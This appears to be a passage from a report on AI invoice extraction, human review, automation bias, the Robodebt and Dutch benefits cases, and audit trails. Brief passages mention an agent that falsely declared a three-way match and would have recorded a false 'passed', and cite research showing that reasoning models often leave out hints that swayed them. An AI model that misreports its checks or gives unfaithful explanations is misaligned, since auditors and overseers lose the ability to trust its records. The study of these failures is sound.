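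Correcting the stored record may not be enough either. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted false statements in 144 constructed conversations with small models that had long-term memory. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the error that remained later in the conversation. Repairing only the follow-up questions that the false statement had influenced removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. In the printer example, the company should recode the old invoices and correct anything based on them, such as next year's office supplies budget.

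### How quickly to learn from corrections

When an accountant changes a suggested code, the correction shows that the suggestion was wrong and what the accountant considers right. *Learning from Accountants* calls this implicit feedback, because it takes no extra work. The time an accountant spends on a field is a weaker signal that may indicate doubt. PredictAP, a company that sells invoice-coding software and works with the article's author, retrains its models every day on customers' corrections.

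The article warns that software that learns too quickly may copy unusual cases and accountants' mistakes. If it learns too slowly, people have to correct the same error repeatedly. The article doesn't measure which speed is best, but a simple rule illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the software suggests the most common code among a supplier's last few confirmed invoices, and the supplier sends one invoice a month.

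| Invoices considered | After one mistaken correction | After a real change of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The next suggestion is wrong | The clerk corrects the code once |
| 3 | The suggestion stays right | The clerk corrects the code twice |
| 12 | The suggestion stays right | The clerk corrects the code seven times, over seven months |

Three invoices is a reasonable compromise. But the software can avoid much of the problem, and possibly months of guessing, by asking the clerk whether a correction applies only to this invoice or also to future ones. The article is right that good answer options are hard to write, so the question should be short and include an "I don't know" option.

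Wang and colleagues tested how quickly old feedback should lose influence when their agent chose how to use its records. On household tasks, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time when the weight of feedback fell by 0.2% per step, which halves it after about 350 steps. The success rate was 88.7% when the weight never fell, 87.3% when it fell by 1% per step, and 90.0% when it fell by 2%. These results are weak evidence for any particular speed, because 2% did better than 1% and each figure is an average of only three runs.

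A system that learns automatically from past approvals should not learn bank account numbers this way. If a clerk approved one forged invoice, the system would come to expect the fraudster's account, and the next genuine invoice would look suspicious.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used inferred incomes to claim back social security benefits in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had income totals for longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the government could claim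 it had overpaid.

Averaging was a simple rule, not machine learning. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described "a system of business rules" that would stay the same until people changed it (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

A small example with an invented benefit shows how the rule created debts. The benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100:

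$$\text{benefit}=\max\bigl(0,\ 600-0.5\times\max(0,\ \text{income}-100)\bigr)$$

Someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working to study. For the other 13 fortnights, they correctly report no income and receive 600 dollars each time. Their income for the year is 26,000 dollars.

1. The software divides 26,000 by 26 and assumes an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight.
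2. At that income, the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × 900, or 150 dollars.
3. The apparent overpayment is 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars over the 13 fortnights.

The person owes nothing. The tax record and their own reports were both correct, so the error came entirely from the inference. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a similar history. An article on Austaxpolicy recounts that she worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study.

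Averaging income can also fail for people who receive benefits all year. If someone earns 2,000 dollars in one fortnight and nothing in the next, they are entitled to nothing in the first and 600 dollars in the second. Averaging their income to 1,000 dollars a fortnight gives an entitlement of 150 dollars each time, or 300 in total, which creates a false debt of 300 dollars.

Irregular incomes were normal among the people affected. An expert report to the Royal Commission, summarised in the Austaxpolicy article, found that fewer than 3% of youth payment recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. The share was about 5% for unemployment and student payments, and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. The government could have found this out by checking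 a sample of its own records before it launched the scheme.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, an online system took over parts of this work in July 2016 that staff had done by hand. The system prompted people to confirm or update their income. The Ombudsman also reported that if people did not respond or left gaps, the system filled the gaps with averaged income. Not responding therefore had the same effect as agreeing with the inference.

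To disprove a debt, people had to find evidence of their earnings, sometimes from years earlier. In The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), the acting ombudsman describes this as moving complicated fact-finding from the department to the individual. The scheme continued until 2019 even though tribunals had rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

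The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Among its 57 recommendations, the commission proposed that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain the process in plain language and make their business rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind such schemes.

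The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2021, the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, in addition to the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund the money.

The court's declarations covered debts based solely on averaging, where the government had no other evidence that the person earned a steady income. An average might still be a reason to look into a case, but it cannot prove a debt. The same limit is sensible for any inferred value that could cost someone money.

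The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, and the court approved a new one on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments by March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

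## What human reviewers do and how many errors they catch

Putting people back into a process like Robodebt helps only if they catch its errors, and in experiments they miss many of them.

Suppose the imaginary company improves its confidence score, so that 2,400 of its 3,000 wrong fields go to reviewers each month instead of 2,000. Reviewers catch 75% of them, or 1,800, and miss 600. Another 600 wrong fields never reach a reviewer. The number of errors left is

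$$3{,}000\times(1-0.80\times 0.75)=1{,}200$$

The final error rate is 1.2% of the 100,000 fields, twice the 0.6% that the company would expect from perfect review.

Sending more fields to review cannot close this gap. If clerks reviewed all 100,000 fields and still caught 75% of the errors, 750 would remain. Raising the catch rate to 90% on the existing queue would leave 840 errors. To match that at a 75% catch rate, the software would have to send 2,880 of the 3,000 wrong fields to review.

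Reviewers also add errors. If the queue holds 20,000 fields, 17,600 of them are correct, and wrongly changing 1% of the correct fields would create 176 new errors. The final error rate would then be about 1.4%.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, suggests that reviewers matter about as much as the software. When reviewers were assumed to correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target using AI flags alone fell from 21 to 17. An equal cut in the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged had the same effect.

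### Reviewing one field

The stamped invoice whose total of 1,250.00 the software misread as 7,250.00 fails the addition rule and goes to a clerk. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, the documentation for a document-processing system from Amazon's cloud business, describes a typical review screen. The clerk first claims the document so that nobody else edits it. The screen shows the page image on the left, with a box around each field, and the fields on the right. Fields that score below the threshold are red, and those that meet it are green.

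Lonkar would also show the text exactly as printed, any rule that converted it to another format, and the results of the automatic checks. The failed sum is the most useful item here because the clerk can use it to work out what to look for.

The colours save time but can mislead. The company's 600 unreviewed errors all score above the threshold, and some are on invoices that a clerk already has open. A clerk who looks only at red fields will miss those errors.

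The wording of the question probably matters too. A clerk can answer "Is 7,250.00 correct?" with a glance at the screen, but "What total is printed on the invoice?" requires reading the page. The clerk then needs four possible actions:

| Action | When the clerk uses it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The page shows the same value | The field moves on |
| Correct | The page shows a different value | The clerk enters it and the software repeats the automatic checks |
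| Reject | The page is unreadable or is not an invoice | The company asks the supplier for a new document |
| Escalate | The clerk cannot decide, or the value is readable but suspicious | A senior clerk decides and payment waits |

Without the last two, a clerk facing an illegible digit has to guess, and the guess enters the records as a value that a person has confirmed. AWS lists no separate action for escalation. A reviewer who is stuck can release the document, but it returns to the queue and the next reviewer has the same problem. Administrators can also skip all remaining reviews of a document, which the software then labels "Review Skipped". The company should make sure its payment system does not treat these documents as checked.

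A clerk who sees the same misreading on five invoices from one supplier should be able to stop automatic acceptance for that supplier. In the AWS system, only administrators can change the settings. That prevents clerks from loosening the threshold to clear the queue, but they then need a quick way to reach someone who can stop automatic acceptance.

Time limits what a reviewer can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court ruled for the creditor by default. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen requirements in each case. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves just over four seconds per page, too little to read the whole file. In an audit of 188 cases that the court had granted, 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a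 judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed an amendment before judgment. The law students who helped with the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. The audit cannot show how many of the errors were due to haste.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had given a case a high score.

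One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

An official who knows only that a case is high-risk can only search the file for faults, and a long file usually contains some. Under the strict rules of the time, a small fault such as a missing signature could lead the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit. The search could therefore seem to confirm the risk score even if the family had acted honestly.

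If the officials had seen nationality listed as a reason, they could at least have objected to it. But showing reasons would not have been enough, because the repayment rules would have stayed just as harsh. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, without the model being involved. The case is strong evidence that the review was badly designed, but it does not show how many false accusations the missing reasons caused. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

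### Checking an answer or entering one first

A clerk can review a field by checking the AI's value or by entering their own value before seeing the AI's. In the second method, software compares the two values and sends the field to another person if they differ.

Entering data a second time finds more errors but takes longer. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues put errors into 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Students who entered the data again were substantially more accurate than those who compared the entries by eye or read them aloud. The errors they did make always came from making the two sets of entries match each other instead of the original sheet, so Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person.

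Suppose a clerk at the imaginary company types the fields in the queue and misreads 5% of them, independently of the software's errors. At most 120 of the 2,400 wrong fields would get the same wrong value from both, compared with the 600 that reviewers now miss. This estimate is optimistic because a stamp that hides a digit from the software also hides it from the clerk. If typing a field takes 30 seconds longer than checking it, typing all 20,000 would add 167 hours a month. Typing only totals and account numbers, about a fifth of the queue, would add 33 hours.

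However, having a person check an AI's answers can be better than having people do the work without AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches during six medical reviews, which combine the results of published studies. With AI, a person checked values extracted by older versions of Claude; without it, people did all the extraction. Across 9,341 items, accuracy was 91.0% with AI and 89.0% without it, and AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major error rates were almost the same, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without it.

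In both processes, the most common error was a missing item. A reviewer who only compares the listed values with the page can easily overlook an omission, so reviewers should also check the page for anything the software left out.

Worledge and colleagues found larger benefits in a controlled study of 66 law students who reviewed debt cases. Students who had help from an AI system were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The system recommended an answer on each legal requirement and cited the relevant quotes and tables in the file. The gains were largest where students had to search long documents, with up to 62% fewer errors. An insurer with long claim files could therefore benefit more than a company with one-page invoices, where a reviewer can find the total in a few seconds.

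### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

The experiment closest to invoice review is *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025). They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors, and they scored each person on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

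| Type of error | Share caught | A similar invoice error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 1,250.00 becomes 1,520.00 |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The net amount becomes the total |
| A value that breaks a definition in the instructions | 31% | A total includes a deposit that the company has already paid |

The 75% catch rate in the running example is reasonable for the first two types but much too high for the third. If the company's 2,400 reviewed errors were split evenly among the three types, reviewers would miss about 880, and the final error rate would be about 1.5%.

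Reviewers can also reject correct answers. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure that came with one table, where recognising it as correct required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. Clearer definitions or a trained reviewer would probably help more with such errors than asking people to pay closer attention.

People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a reason not to let only the software's strongest supporters review its output. But sceptics rejected more correct values, so the finding doesn't mean that a company should hire only sceptics.

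In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, a selection that resembles a review queue. The model got only 46 of them right. People who saw its top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. It did not significantly change their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where a company most needs a reviewer.

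Experiments with online workers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the result. A clerk who has to answer for a wrong payment may be more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

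### When errors are rare

More than half of the scored figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were wrong, compared with only 12% in the company's queue. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blood images. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. If the company's reviewers missed that share of the 2,400 errors, the final error rate would be about 1.8%. Reading a printed number is easier than judging a cell, so the reviewers may miss a smaller share.

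Reviewers could miss a larger share of errors as extraction improves and errors become rarer. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored employees will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Adding thousands of high-scoring fields to the review queue as a precaution could have the same effect, because it would make errors rarer in the queue.

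Taking a majority vote did not help in the experiment with 10% cancerous cells. Majorities of seven missed more than individuals did. If each person independently catches 48.9%, a majority of three catches

$$3(0.489)^2-2(0.489)^3\approx 48.3\%$$

and larger groups do worse still. For invoices, it is better to investigate whenever any reviewer objects. Two independent reviewers who each catch 75% would then catch 94% between them, while a majority of three would catch only 84% and need more staff. The cost is more false alarms.

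A company can make errors seem less rare by mixing fields with known answers, including planted errors, into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they were right. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the share among the images with known answers rose from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

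They also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. Averaging nine people's answers, and recalibrating both the individual answers and the averages, reduced the share of missed cells to about 9%, compared with 28% for groups that answered yes or no. Recalibrating only each person's answers raised the individual miss rate to around 60%. Having nine people review each field would be far too expensive for invoices, but a company could plant more errors cheaply.

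The planted errors should be copies of real errors the company found in earlier checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that artificial errors can make detection look better than it is, perhaps because they are easier to notice. The software also has to restore the correct values before anyone pays the invoice.

The same study tested how a reviewer's expectations affect its work, using an AI model as the reviewer. When the model was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, but the true share was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final texts contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true share, it looked something up in every review, and none of the final texts contained a wrong figure. People may behave differently, but it takes no extra effort to tell clerks that 12% of the fields in their queue are wrong instead of giving them the 3% rate for all fields.

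### Other ways to help reviewers

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people an AI model's evidence without its conclusion helped them check factual claims that the model was unsure about. When the model's judgement was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, seeing the evidence did not change their accuracy. Displays that included the judgement helped more when it was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, so they did not raise overall accuracy.

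Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. But well-chosen explanations can help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. When an algorithm chose which AI-written analysis to show them, they were almost always the least likely to follow wrong recommendations and the least likely to reject right ones. For a bank account number, a cropped image of the number is better evidence than a written justification of the software's reading.

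Highlighting seems to help mainly with speed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A company that pays for AI summaries could therefore be spending more without catching more errors. Highlighting also needs to be tested on the company's own screens, because opening and following links can take longer than looking at a short page.

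If a second clerk independently caught 75% of the 600 errors that the first one missed, 150 would remain, but the real gain is likely to be smaller. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract results from drug trials and other medical trials, then cross-check them. The study-level error rate fell by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for the others.

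If the company's second review also caught a third of the missed errors, it would find 200. At 30 seconds per field and €40 an hour, rechecking the whole queue would cost about €6,700, or €33 per error found. Rechecking is worthwhile for errors that cost €150 each, but not for misspelt street names.

Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse, and was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%). The requirement is still a poor fit for payment workflows, where a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

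Requiring a written reason only for rejections could have the same effect, though none of these experiments tested required reasons. A fairer design would ask for similar effort to confirm or correct a value, for example by having the clerk click on it on the page first. If a text box were mandatory, clerks would probably just type "checked".

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying their best. Either way, there is little reason to pay bonuses before fixing unclear instructions.

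**Rotation and workload limits.** The evidence for rotating reviewers and limiting their workload is weaker. The Los Angeles files show that a workload can far exceed what anyone could read, but the audit did not compare different workloads, and none of the experiments described here tested rotation. A company can test both cheaply by planting the same kinds of error at the start and end of a shift. If the catch rate doesn't fall, rotating staff every hour only adds interruptions.

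### Measuring the reviewers

Lonkar proposes a set of measures for human review but did not test them with reviewers. The table shows one way to calculate them, using the running example in the first three rows and invented figures in the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction yield | Errors corrected, out of all fields reviewed | 1,800 of 20,000 = 9% |
| False acceptances | Wrong fields accepted, out of all wrong fields reviewed | 600 of 2,400 = 25% |
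| False corrections | Correct fields changed, out of all correct fields reviewed | 176 of 17,600 = 1% |
| Agreement | Fields on which two reviewers decide alike, out of those both reviewed | 470 of 500 = 94% |
| Review time | Median time per field | 30 seconds |
| Unresolved cases | Fields still open after a week, out of all fields reviewed | 200 of 20,000 = 1% |

Most of these measures are easy to misread on their own. A correction yield that falls from 9% to 4% could mean the software has improved or clerks have stopped looking. Very short review times are suspicious, but average times may reveal little. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A low number of unresolved cases can mean clerks are guessing.

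Agreement is misleading when most fields are correct, because two clerks who approve everything agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Worledge and colleagues had students check the balance in each debt case. The students agreed 92% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement.

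False acceptances matter most and are the hardest to count, because nobody knows which approved fields are wrong. Planting known errors gives an estimate of how many reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 75 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66% and 83%.

A company can also estimate a reviewer's catch rate without planting errors, by having two reviewers independently check the same fields. If the second finds 75 real errors and the first found 60 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60 out of 75, or 80%. This estimate is too high if some errors are hard for everyone, such as the definitions that most people got wrong in the emissions experiment. To account for those errors, the company needs a specialist to recheck a sample of approved fields.

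## Records that let an output be traced and checked

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct how an organisation produced, checked and used an output. A specialist who rechecks an approved field needs the page, the value the software extracted, and the clerk's decision. An auditor who checks it a year later needs more, because by then the clerk may have left and the company may have replaced the model and changed the threshold.

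### Five questions about one payment

Suppose an auditor picks a payment of €1,250.00 from the accounts and asks:

1. Which document did this value come from, and where is it on the page?
2. Which software produced it, with which settings?
3. Which checks ran, and what were the results?
4. Who changed the value, and why?
5. What did the company do with it?

An ordinary accounting entry answers only the last question. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), investigators in many organisations have to piece together the other answers from configuration files, software logs and email threads.

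The invented record below covers all five. It concerns the stamped invoice whose total the software read as 7,250.00.

| Question | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Document identifier | INV-2026-11-0412 |
| Source | Hash of the file (shortened) | 9f3c…e1a7 |
| Source | Received | 3 November 2026, 09:12:04 UTC |
| Source | Location of the value | Page 1, lower right, with coordinates |
| Software | Original value | 7,250.00 EUR |
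| Software | Model and settings | Model name, version 4.2, temperature 0 |
| Software | Prompt version | Invoice prompt 31 |
| Software | Retrieved records | Purchase order 5521, version 2; supplier record 1047 as of 09:12 |
| Checks | Confidence score | 0.987 |
| Checks | Threshold | 0.982, approved by the accounts payable manager on 1 October |
| Checks | Rule results | Format passed; net plus tax failed; purchase order failed |
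| Checks | Route | Human review, because two rules failed |
| Change | Reviewer | Clerk 17, who saw the software's value first |
| Change | Final value | 1,250.00 EUR |
| Change | Reason | "Stamp covers first digit. Net and tax add up to 1,250.00." |
| Change | Opened and corrected | 10:40:05 and 10:40:47 UTC |
| Change | Rules after correction | All passed |
| Action | Payment | PAY-88307, 1,250.00 EUR, 1 December 2026 |
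| Action | Payment approved by | Finance officer 4 |

The score was above the threshold, so without the rule results an auditor could not tell why a clerk saw this invoice. The clerk's reason is just as useful because it shows that the clerk calculated the total from the net and tax amounts, so the addition rule was bound to pass afterwards. Only the match with the purchase order independently supports the correction.

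A version number is useful only if the company also keeps the version it refers to. If the company doesn't store the text of prompt 31 and the second version of the purchase order, an auditor will find only the current versions. The program that runs a check, rather than the agent, should also record the result. Otherwise, the agent described earlier that declared a three-way match without a goods receipt would have recorded a false "passed".

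Ojewale and colleagues also want human decisions about the system in the same log, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. If the manager lowers the threshold for two weeks to clear a backlog, the log should record that waiver. Otherwise an auditor who finds a threshold of 0.970 in November can't tell an authorised exception from a mistake. Barbera (2026) argues in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI* that nobody can audit an accounts payable (AP) process that the organisation has not defined. Even a complete log is of limited use without a document that sets out how the process should work.

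### What auditors accept as evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, applies to auditors rather than to the companies they audit, but a company that cannot supply the evidence will have a slower and more expensive audit.

The standard does not list the fields an AI log should contain. When a company produces information itself, auditors can either test whether it is accurate and complete or test the controls meant to ensure this, including automated ones. At the imaginary company, an auditor testing the information directly would check accuracy by comparing a sample of extracted totals with the pages. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from the documents received, because an invoice that the software lost will not be in the list of payments.

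The second option depends heavily on the audit trail. The auditor could repeat the addition rule on all 10,000 invoices from a month and compare the results with the stored ones, which the PCAOB calls reperformance. The auditor could also inspect the records to check that an authorised person approved each payment. Under the PCAOB's standards, asking staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works.

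In audits of financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor has to understand where the company got any electronic document that came from outside and how the company processed it, then test either the document for modifications or the controls over it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) includes purchase orders and shipping documents among its examples, and supplier invoices probably count too. The auditor can skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that a modification made the information unreliable. An untouched PDF hashed on arrival fits this exemption much better than the data a model extracted from it.

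For a paper invoice, the hash covers only the scan. The PCAOB treats a digitised document as less reliable than the original, and how reliable it is depends on the controls over the conversion, so the mailroom's scanning procedure is also part of the evidence.

Auditors have had trouble with this kind of testing. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reports that inspectors found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how audit firms evaluate data from clients and third parties.

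Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is revising its own standard on audit evidence, ISA 500. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would keep the standard based on principles instead of adding rules for particular technologies, so companies probably won't get an official list of log fields. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

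### Tracing a result and reproducing it

Tracing a result means using stored records to find out what happened, while reproducing it means running the software again and getting the same output. The sample record makes the 7,250.00 traceable, but the same model might give a different output for the same page next year, or even a minute later.

The provider of a hosted model can change the software behind it without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns about this and recommends keeping raw outputs. Some providers return a "system fingerprint", an identifier for their current setup, which can at least show that something has changed.

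The way servers handle requests can also make a model answer identical requests differently, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculated probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0.

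Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times for each task and temperature. At temperature 0, the two smallest models gave identical output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only two of 16 runs. The researchers conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work. Five models on different services are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. The batch explanation also makes the servers at least as likely a cause as model size.

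Whether repeated runs give the same output also depends on the type of output. Database queries stayed the same even with some randomness switched on, while only 25% to 75% of answers to questions about company reports did. An invoice total in a fixed format is probably more like a database query in this respect.

Auditors can usually check an output without rerunning the model. They can open the stored page, see the stamp, and add up the net and tax amounts. The rules give the same results on the same inputs, and so should a trained confidence score if the company has kept that version of the score and its input signals. The company should store the language model's raw response, because running the model again may not reproduce it.

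Rerunning the model is still useful for investigating a fault. If the model misreads the total in all of five new attempts, the stamp is a likely cause. If it now reads 1,250.00 correctly, that isn't evidence that the old record is wrong.

### How linked hashes reveal changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let users edit or delete old ones. When a clerk corrects a total from 7,250.00 to 1,250.00, the software adds an entry with the new total and keeps the old entry. An administrator may be able to bypass this restriction, so some logs also link entries with hashes.

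A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In the Python library that Ojewale and colleagues built as a demonstration, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces results too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It adds the amount to ten times the previous hash, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder, starting with a previous hash of 0. Someone might later try to hide the misreading by changing the first amount from 7,250 to 1,250.

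| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software extracts the total | 7,250 | 72 | 86 |
| Clerk corrects the total | 1,250 | 30 | 73 |
| Company pays | 1,250 | 95 | 40 |

An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 86 instead of the stored 72. If the culprit has replaced the 72 as well, the second hash no longer fits, and so on down the chain. A culprit who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash and make the chain consistent again. The last hash is then 40, so the company needs to have given the original 95 to someone outside the culprit's control, such as the auditor or a timestamping service. (With only 97 possible values, the toy version would also miss about one change in 97. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.)

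Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain also shows whether someone has cut the log short. For a simple chain, this works only if the auditor already has the latest hash or the number of entries. If someone deletes the payment entry from the end of the log, the first two hashes still match.

None of this ensures that an entry is correct. If the clerk types 1,520.00 by mistake or works under a colleague's login, the chain preserves the error. It also can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote, but the company can look for missing entries by comparing totals. If 10,000 invoices arrive in a month, there should be 10,000 results for the addition rule, even if some of them are "not run". Ojewale and colleagues add that a log shows the order of events but not what caused them. An investigator who finds that errors rose the day after a prompt change still has to test whether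 the prompt was responsible.

### Evidence, reason codes and written explanations

Three kinds of material can sit next to a value as its "explanation", and a record should keep them apart.

| Material | Example for the stamped total | What a reviewer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The image of the total and its coordinates | Checking the value against the document |
| Calculated reason code | "Familiar position raised the score most" | Seeing which signals moved the confidence score |
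| Written explanation | "The total appears next to 'Amount due'" | Deciding where to look |

Reason codes like those in the OCBC study show why a confidence score was high, but not why the language model read a 1 as a 7. A written explanation is also generated by a language model, and may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights acknowledge hints that influence their answers. The hints were added to multiple-choice questions and included, for example, a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts that models write before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the answers themselves. If that gap holds for invoice processing, a company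 that stores only the final explanation loses much of the information about what influenced the output.

These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The experiment is still relevant to enrichment, because if the prompt includes last month's invoice for 7,250.00, the model might copy that total and then give the page as the source in its explanation.

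There is also more encouraging evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. Other models then predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

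$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The gains were between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. On this measure, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a 20% gain, because it is 4 of a possible 20 points. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

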